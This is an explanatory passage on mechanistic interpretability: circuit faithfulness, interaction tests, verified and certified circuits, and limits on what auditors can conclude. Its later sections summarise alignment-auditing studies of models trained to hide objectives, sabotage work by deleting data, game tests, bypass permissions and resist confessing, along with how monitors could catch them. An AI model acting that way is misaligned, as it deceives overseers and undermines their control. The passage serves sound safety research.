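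CoAx avoids the problem of large groups by removing the whole starting set at once, but a mistake in that set can ruin the results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested 16 wrong sets of three heads, selected from 5,000 to match the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. With these sets, the ROC-AUC for finding the name movers' backups fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Adding unrelated heads to the correct set did less harm, lowering the score to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four. Leaving out name movers did almost no harm, since one of the three was enough to reach 0.94. If another method is used to choose the starting set, a few components that are almost certainly right are therefore better than a longer list.

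## How can one test whether an explanation is missing something?

The test that takes the least compute is to remove a set of components together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. If the two differ, some of the components interact, though the test doesn't identify which ones. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, it takes 28 runs per prompt: one with the model intact, 26 with a single head removed and one with all 26 removed.

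### When the sum agrees

If the two numbers agree, either the components don't interact or their interactions roughly cancel, as MacLeod and colleagues point out. Suppose A and B form an AND circuit, C and D form an OR circuit, and the output is the sum of the two circuits' outputs. Removing A or B alone lowers the output by 1, and removing C or D alone doesn't change it, so the single effects sum to 2. Removing all four also lowers the output by 2, so the set passes the test even though both pairs interact strongly. Testing each pair separately reveals this, because removing A and B together lowers the output by 1 instead of the expected 2, and removing C and D together lowers it by 1 instead of 0.

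Trained models contain interactions of both signs, as the MLPs in the Greater-Than task showed, so some are likely to cancel in any large set. Averaging over prompts can hide interactions in the same way, which is a reason to compare the two numbers prompt by prompt. The test also doesn't detect interactions with components outside the set. For example, the three name movers pass it easily, even though they interact strongly with their backups.

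### Interactions relative to an average

A more systematic approach is to split the output into separate terms for single inputs and for interactions. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, define these terms relative to a dataset, so that "removing" an input means replacing it with values drawn from the data. For a function of two inputs, the output at $(x_0, y_0)$ is the sum of four terms:

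- the average output over the dataset
- the effect of $x_0$, averaged over values of $y$
- the effect of $y_0$, averaged over values of $x$
- the interaction, which is whatever remains.

For the product $f = xy$, with averages $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, this gives

$$x_0y_0 = \mathbb{E}[XY] + (x_0-\mu_x)\mu_y + \mu_x(y_0-\mu_y) + \underbrace{(x_0-\mu_x)(y_0-\mu_y) - \text{Cov}(X,Y)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

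The table shows this calculation for inputs that are 0 or 1 equally often. The inputs are independent in the first dataset and always equal in the second.

| Dataset | Input | Average | Effect of $x$ | Effect of $y$ | Interaction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Independent | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Always equal | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
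| Always equal | (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Always equal | (1, 0), not in the data | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

If the inputs are always equal, the interaction is zero on every example because the product equals half the sum. An additive explanation would therefore pass any test on this dataset. The first example where the inputs differ has an interaction of −0.5. MacLeod and colleagues hope that novel interactions of this kind could serve as a warning in deployment.

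They also define an average interaction for the whole dataset, which they call the *generalized covariance*:

$$K = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X_1, Y_1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X_1, Y_2)\right],$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to two examples drawn independently from the dataset. The first average takes both inputs from the same example, and the second takes them from separate examples. For a product, the difference is the ordinary covariance. It is 0 for the independent dataset and 0.25 for the dataset where the inputs are always equal, so it gives the opposite verdict to the interactions in the table. The generalized covariance measures whether it matters that the two values occurred together in the data. It is zero for any function of independent inputs, even XOR.

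Averaging the interactions of individual examples doesn't help either. MacLeod and colleagues prove that the average over the dataset is always zero, so one would have to report the interactions' typical size instead. With more inputs, the full decomposition has a term for every subset, so it is as impractical as the Möbius transform.

### The interaction inside a faithfulness score

A faithfulness test removes everything outside the circuit, so it is itself a joint ablation and its result depends on interactions. As described earlier, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small does less damage on average (3.68) than ablating only the IOI circuit's 26 heads (4.75), and the same was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52, because those heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the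 circuit is present and lower it by 1.08 when it is absent.

The other heads may become harmful because they favour the name that occurs more often in the prompt. With only the circuit ablated, they still process the original prompt, in which "John" occurs twice, but the S-inhibition heads no longer steer the model away from "John". With all 144 heads ablated, no head carries information about which of the two names occurs twice.

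One can measure this interaction without any special experiment. Let $T$ be the effect of ablating everything, $K$ the effect of ablating the circuit and $F$ the effect of ablating the rest. In the definitions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues use in *Slaying the Hydra*, faithfulness is $1 - F/T$ and the kill score is $K/T$. Since $T = K + F + \text{xINT}$,

$$\text{kill} - \text{faithfulness} = -\frac{\text{xINT}}{T}.$$

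For the IOI circuit, the kill score is 1.29 and faithfulness is 0.61. The two would be equal if the circuit and the rest of the model didn't interact. A circuit with a backup elsewhere would instead have high faithfulness and a low kill score. Many papers report only faithfulness, which doesn't show whether the circuit interacts with the rest of the model.

How researchers summarise faithfulness across circuit sizes can also change which ranking of components scores higher. *Slaying the Hydra* compares two rankings for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first recovers the behaviour with very small circuits, while the second recovers nothing until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, and then outperforms the full model. The second ranking scores higher on the usual summary, the area under the faithfulness curve (1.01 to 0.94). The first scores higher on a summary that gives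 more weight to small circuits and no credit for outperforming the full model (0.76 to 0.59).

### How much circuits vary

According to *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that common faithfulness measures are sensitive to how the evaluation is set up. The circuits also vary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with a different sample.

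When connections in GPT-2 small were patched exactly, a connection's effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Variation between prompts isn't necessarily a problem, because averaging over 100 prompts reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to an error of about 5% of the mean. But a circuit includes only connections that score above a cutoff, so even small errors can add or remove connections near the cutoff.

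Méloux and colleagues then made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. The table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits (the connections they share divided by the connections in either) and the circuit error (how often the circuit's answer differs from the model's). Both are averages over three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

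| What changed | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.44 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.15 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

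Many of these circuits were poor. A circuit error of 0.44 means that the circuit disagreed with the model almost half the time, and instability in such poor circuits is weak evidence about good ones. A comparison on Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model is more worrying. Two variants of EAP-IG, which differed in how they combined scores and in the replacement values they used, produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections. Their errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086.

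We would expect this instability if the model could do the task in several ways and each search found a different one. Méloux and colleagues caution that the instability doesn't prove this, because sampling noise and approximation error can also cause it.

### Hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the properties of an ideal circuit into three statistical tests:

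- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters more than at least 90% of connections on random paths added to it.

They applied these to two circuits in compiled Tracr programs and to four that researchers had found by hand in trained models. The docstring circuit predicts variable names in Python documentation.

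| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data contain too little evidence against it, so using fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the tests miss a real failure.

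The minimality test has a different problem because it removes connections one at a time. If either of two connections is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both appear unnecessary and a circuit that correctly includes a backup can fail the test. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, without losing faithfulness. Some of these connections may be irrelevant and others may be backups, but measuring faithfulness doesn't show which are which.

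The circuits did much better on a weaker test, in which the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. Shi and colleagues also found another form of the all-heads result. Removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This happened when they replaced the removed connections' values with values from a corrupted prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros, so the interaction between a circuit and the rest of the model depends on the type of ablation.

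### Stronger standards

All of these tests sample a limited number of prompts and interventions. The methods in the next table aim for more.

| Method | What it establishes | For which inputs | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | An estimate of how much performance an explanation preserves | Samples from a chosen dataset | Small transformers |
| Compact proofs | A minimum accuracy | Every possible input | One-layer transformers |
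| Verified circuits | A maximum difference between circuit and model | Every input in a small region around given examples | Image models with 8 to 72 scored components |
| Certified circuits | Stable choice of components, with 99.9% confidence | Any dataset within a set number of edits | GPT-2 small and standard image models |

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what each component computes. For example, the hypothesis might be that an attention head detects only whether a name occurs twice. On a prompt where a name does occur twice, the experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on another such prompt. They make replacements like this throughout the model at once, using outputs from random prompts for components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform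 about as well as before.

Causal scrubbing makes all its replacements at once, so interactions between them affect the result. But a hypothesis that omits a backup component can still pass, because the main component keeps working while the backup receives random values. The method is therefore better at rejecting explanations than at showing that they are complete.

Gross and colleagues took a stricter approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. Running the model on every possible list is a proof, but a very long one. An explanation can shorten it, for example by showing that the model always attends more to larger numbers, which covers many lists at once. The proof must also allow for the worst case in everything the explanation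 leaves out, so it can't assume that interactions are zero. These worst-case allowances compound with each step, which makes the approach hard to extend to larger models.

### Verified circuits

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's throughout a continuous region of inputs. They join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input, then use a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. Their greedy search removes a component only if the program can prove that this difference stays within a set tolerance for every image in a small region around each of three examples. The table compares the results with those of a search that checks only the three examples.

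| Task | Components in the model | Ordinary circuit | Share of ordinary circuits that are robust | Verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

Most of the ordinary circuits stopped matching the model somewhere in the region, and adding a few components prevented this. The verified search took about 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary search took under a second. The regions are also small. When Hadad and colleagues made the region for handwritten digits five times wider, the verified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

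These circuits hold the removed components at zero. Hadad and colleagues can also certify a circuit for every value the removed components could take on inputs in the region. On CIFAR-10, this required keeping 65.6 of the 72 components.

Removing components one at a time can't establish that a circuit is minimal. Suppose a network computes $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x$ for inputs between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so a greedy search would keep all three, even though removing both ReLU terms together leaves the output the same.

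This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness lacks this property, since the 13-head IOI circuit is more faithful than the 26-head one. Hadad and colleagues prove that a combination of their two guarantees has it, provided that any mix of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. This condition is demanding because activations in later layers normally depend on those in earlier ones.

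When the property does hold, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every *blocking set*, meaning a set of components whose removal breaks the model's behaviour. If A and B are backups for each other, the pair is a blocking set, but neither component is one alone. The smallest circuit needs only one of them, so it omits the other. The list of blocking sets is therefore more useful than the circuit for finding missed backups. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components in the 31-neuron model, which has 4,991 candidate sets. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would give almost 500,000.

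### Certified circuits

Anani and colleagues certify that a circuit doesn't depend too much on the examples used to find it. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, and run the search on those that remain.
2. Do this for 1,000 random deletions, and count how often the search selects each component.
3. Include a component if the search selects it more than a fraction $\tau$ of the time, with a statistical margin for the limited number of runs. Exclude it if the search rejects it that often. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

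Suppose someone edits $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all the edited examples, and the search then receives the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most $1 - p^r$. A rate above $\tau$ stays above one half as long as

$$r \leq \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p}.$$

For images, Anani and colleagues used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which allows one edit. With larger datasets, they could certify up to 59 edits. Their claim that the decision to include a component can't change within this limit is slightly too strong, because the derivation guarantees only a majority. One edit could lower a selection rate from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority but no longer enough for inclusion.

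In GPT-2 small, the certified IOI circuit had 58% fewer connections than the smallest EAP-IG circuit with the same peak accuracy, and both produced the right name on every test prompt. In image models, certified circuits were also more accurate than ordinary ones, including on unusual images. Unstable components often seem to respond to incidental features, such as the wrist in pictures of digital watches.

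A stable explanation can still be incomplete, though. If two components can replace each other and the search picks each half the time, the method abstains on both. If the search never detects a dormant backup, the method certifies with 99.9% confidence that the backup doesn't belong in the circuit.

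## What can an auditor conclude from attributions?

An auditor can use attributions and a single intervention to show that part of a model contributed to a behaviour. With more tests, the auditor can show that removing that part ends the behaviour on the inputs tested. Nobody can yet rule out other causes of the behaviour in a large language model, although people deciding whether to release the model usually care most about this.

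### Three claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "This part contributed" | One sound intervention |
| "Removing this part removes the behaviour" | The removal itself, and a search for backups |
| "Nothing else drives the behaviour" | A limit on the total effect of everything unmeasured, including on new inputs |

An auditor can establish from a single example that part of a model contributed to an answer. If replacing a head's output with its value on a matched prompt changes the answer, the head contributed on that prompt. The replacement should be a value the model could plausibly produce, since an artificial one can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Neither an attribution graph nor a Shapley value can substitute for this test. The graph holds attention fixed, and the Shapley value may be no better than a guess at predicting how the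 output responds to a change. If the intervention has no effect, the part may still have contributed, because a backup may have made up for its loss.

High scores also don't establish that removing a part would end the behaviour. Removing all three of GPT-2 small's name movers barely affects its answers on the IOI task, because other heads compensate. An auditor therefore has to remove the part, test the behaviour, and then measure the other components again with the part missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used this second round of measurements to add heads to an IOI circuit that lacked its backup heads. This roughly halved the paper's measure of incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24.

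Even after a successful removal, the behaviour may still occur at a low rate. If it never appears in tests on 1,000 random prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), because a behaviour that common has a 5% chance of never appearing ($0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$). The 0.3% limit applies only to prompts like the ones tested.

To claim that nothing else drives the behaviour, an auditor needs a limit on the sum of all the unmeasured effects. Suppose someone has shown that each of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small has an interaction no larger than 0.01. If all the interactions had the same sign, they could add up to 103, far more than the average IOI logit difference of 3.56. With random signs the total would typically be about 1 at most, but the auditor would need evidence that the signs are random. To guarantee that the pairs alone could not reverse an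 answer, the auditor would have to show that each interaction is smaller than about 0.00035, and groups of three or more heads would need separate limits. Proofs and verified circuits provide guarantees of this kind, but so far only for very small models or small regions of input.

### A behaviour that needs several conditions

Suppose a model misbehaves only when $k$ conditions all hold, and each holds independently half the time. Switching one condition changes the output only if the other $k-1$ hold, which happens in one of every $2^{k-1}$ settings.

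| Conditions needed | How often the behaviour occurs | How often switching one condition matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 512 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 524,288 |

If the output is 1 when the model misbehaves and 0 otherwise, the last column also gives each condition's average effect. With ten conditions, the average is about 0.002, even though every condition is necessary for the misbehavior. An auditor who changes one condition in each of 1,000 random prompts has a 14% chance of seeing no effect. With 20 conditions, the chance is 99.8%.

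Noise makes the problem worse. If unrelated variation between prompts has a standard deviation of 0.1, an auditor needs more than 10,000 prompts to distinguish an average effect of 0.002 from zero, and each additional condition roughly quadruples that number. The same calculation applies to backups. If any one of ten components can produce an answer, and each is missing half the time, removing one matters only when the other nine are all missing, which happens in 1 of 512 settings.

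These averages are small because they include all the prompts where the behaviour doesn't occur. On a prompt where all ten conditions hold, removing any one of them stops the behaviour, so each gets the maximum score of 1. Attribution can therefore work very well once the auditor has an example of the misbehaviour, but they may not have one.

A behaviour this rare in tests may still matter after release, because the conditions that trigger it may well occur together. Access to real credentials, a live system and a long task without supervision are all more common in deployment than in tests, and they often coincide. Suppose the first of the ten conditions is on half the time, and each of the others has a 90% chance of being on when all the previous ones are. The behaviour then occurs on about one prompt in five ($0.5 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.19$), compared with one in 1,024 when the conditions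 are independent.

### Looking for hidden behaviours

In the best-known test of auditing with interpretability, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of its training data.

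The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of interpretability from the value of reading the training data. The teams also had to find only what the model was trained to pursue, not trace the computation behind it or show that the model had no other hidden objective. Interpretability gave the teams leads that they could check by other means.

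Anthropic later automated the exercise. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigator agent that found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when a second agent combined the findings of several investigations. A separate agent, which only talked with the test models, found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in them. Anthropic used this agent in its assessment of Claude 4.

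A test with a single hidden objective gives little basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The four versions differed in whether the model learned the behaviour from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in how strongly the researchers trained it not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with at most one extra tool, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

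| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

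The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The paper tested sparse autoencoders, steering and other ways of reading activations, none of which measures how components combine to produce an output, so its results provide little evidence about how useful circuits or interaction scores would be.

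A sparse autoencoder clearly helped in one case, where the model was sceptical of AI regulation but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. The agent took its topic from these features, then used ordinary prompts about AI policy until the bias became clear. It did not learn how the model produced the bias. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 successes each.

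Another model secretly wrote code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found relevant features, related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

Behaviours with a hidden condition were harder to find with interpretability. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the interpretability tools helped. When the agent could make the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Many of these invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition to test.

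Prompting isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

### What an average can hide

A behavioural audit at Anthropic ran into the problem of fading averages. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign versions and ran Anthropic's usual automated audit on all five, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to find the saboteurs.

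The auditor classified all five models correctly. The automated report and average scores identified only the most blatant saboteur. The other two saboteurs had average scores similar to those of the benign models, even though the sabotage labels on individual transcripts were almost always correct. The auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Auditors who use attributions should probably similarly look at the largest interactions on individual prompts before averaging.

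This was a relatively easy test, because the saboteurs were not trained to hide and one wrote openly about its goal in its reasoning. The evidence, which was all behavioural, supports the claim that the audit can catch a model that sabotages openly and fairly often, but not the claim that a model that passes has no hidden trigger.

### Internal evidence in system cards

A *system card* is the document a developer publishes to describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's recent cards use interpretability to explain particular incidents. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: the claim that a model considered it legitimate to get around its permissions, and the claim that a model was aware that its cleanup code hid its misbehaviour.

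Such statements describe what the model represented internally, but they usually matter for what they imply about causes. If a model bypassed a permission check because it considered the bypass legitimate, we would expect it not to bypass the check when doing so was clearly forbidden. Reading the activations can't establish that the model would behave this way, because it involves no intervention.

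Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such readings help predict causes. Their system searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behaviours, edited the prompts, and sampled the model 30 times per edit to see whether the behaviour changed. Another agent then saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a tool for reading the model's activations, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two systems that describe activations in words.

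None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models, three families of predictor and several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better. The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never a causal link between them. In one case, a tool's description of what the model was doing helped the agent infer that misleading parameter names had caused a coding error. Other outputs left out the relevant information or misled the agent, which offset such successes.

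The behaviours were mostly simple, and anyone with access to the model could test an edit by running it. System cards often cover more sophisticated behaviour that can't be tested this way, and interpretability might be more useful there. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive, and recommend stating which evidence was already visible in the transcript. This seems right, because without that comparison a reader can't tell whether the internal evidence added anything.

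### An outside review of a broader safety claim

Companies also make broader claims about what their models will not do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For context-dependent misalignment, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The calculation with $k$ conditions supports this distinction, since even a large set of tests can easily miss a behaviour that depends on many conditions.

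METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

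The review concerned Anthropic's whole case and did not assess attribution methods. It is still a useful example of how outsiders weigh such evidence, because the reviewers distinguished whether a conclusion is probably true from whether the evidence would have revealed that it was false. An auditor can apply the same standard to a circuit by asking whether the tests would have found a backup if one existed. METR's own evidence was also limited, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing.

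Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the problem is more general. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for outsiders to verify.

### How much understanding an audit needs

Researchers disagree about how much of a model an auditor must understand. Some argue for aiming at a complete mechanistic account, because only that can support the claim that an auditor has found everything that drives a behaviour. Tests can miss a behaviour that has never occurred, even though the computation that would produce it is already in the weights.

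The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, has an ambitious plan of this kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes using the structure a model learns during training to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, even without an example of such a failure. An algorithm would produce the estimate, so no human would have to understand the whole model. ARC conjectures that for any computation with random inputs, some method of this kind can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling.

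The main reply is that this is still far from a method for auditing language models. Matching the accuracy of sampling may also be insufficient for rare failures. If a failure has probability $p$, always estimating zero gives a squared error of $p^2$, while $n$ random samples give an expected squared error of about $p/n$. The zero estimate is useless, yet it is at least as accurate as sampling until $n$ exceeds $1/p$, which is about a million samples for a behaviour with 20 conditions.

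ARC had hoped to beat sampling by a modest factor in every case. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report methods that do so for several problems, including estimating how often random inputs satisfy a long list of conditions at once, which resembles the calculation above. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the conjecture that this is possible in every case. The counterexample doesn't affect the original conjecture, which only requires matching sampling.

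A second position is that partial interpretability is useful as one safeguard among several. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is unlikely to provide high confidence that a model is safe. But because other methods also have serious weaknesses, Nanda considered an imperfect additional check worth having. Later that year, Nanda's team set out a similar programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on concrete tasks and trying simple methods first. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also combines methods, using fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

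The best argument for this approach is that different methods miss different things. In *AuditBench*, the agent with Petri's transcripts did slightly worse overall than the agent with ordinary chat. But it identified the models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. Ordinary chat was better at identifying the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare (60 of 64 runs, compared with 37). If three independent checks each miss 20% of dangerous models, together they miss only 0.8%.

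The checks may not be independent. Behavioural tests, monitoring during tests and attributions averaged over test prompts all fail if the trigger never appears in the prompts. In that case, three checks could miss almost as many models as one. An interpretability tool helps most if it can detect something without the trigger, as the sparse autoencoder might by suggesting a topic to investigate.

MacLeod and colleagues take a third position, that auditors could watch a released model for new interactions, meaning ones that did not appear on data humans had checked carefully.

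This works well even for a behaviour that depends on many conditions. Suppose each of ten components detects one condition, and the model misbehaves only when all ten are active. If the conditions never all hold in the checked data, removing any of the components changes nothing, and every interaction is zero. On the first input where they all hold, removing any two components has the same effect as removing one, so all 45 pairs have a cross-interaction of −1. The signal doesn't weaken as the number of conditions grows, and the auditor needs no earlier example of the misbehaviour. The method would be most useful when the output looks harmless, as when a model deceives its overseers.

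But harmless inputs also produce new interactions. MacLeod and colleagues point out that replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English one hardly affects a classifier's judgement that the sentence is French. The words provide redundant evidence, so interactions are a normal part of recognising a language. If 0.1% of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small triggered a false alarm on a given prompt, the monitor would raise about ten false alarms. Measuring every pair while a large model runs would also be far too slow, so a practical monitor would have to choose which interactions to watch. And if the checked data already contained an undetected harmful interaction, the monitor would treat it as normal.
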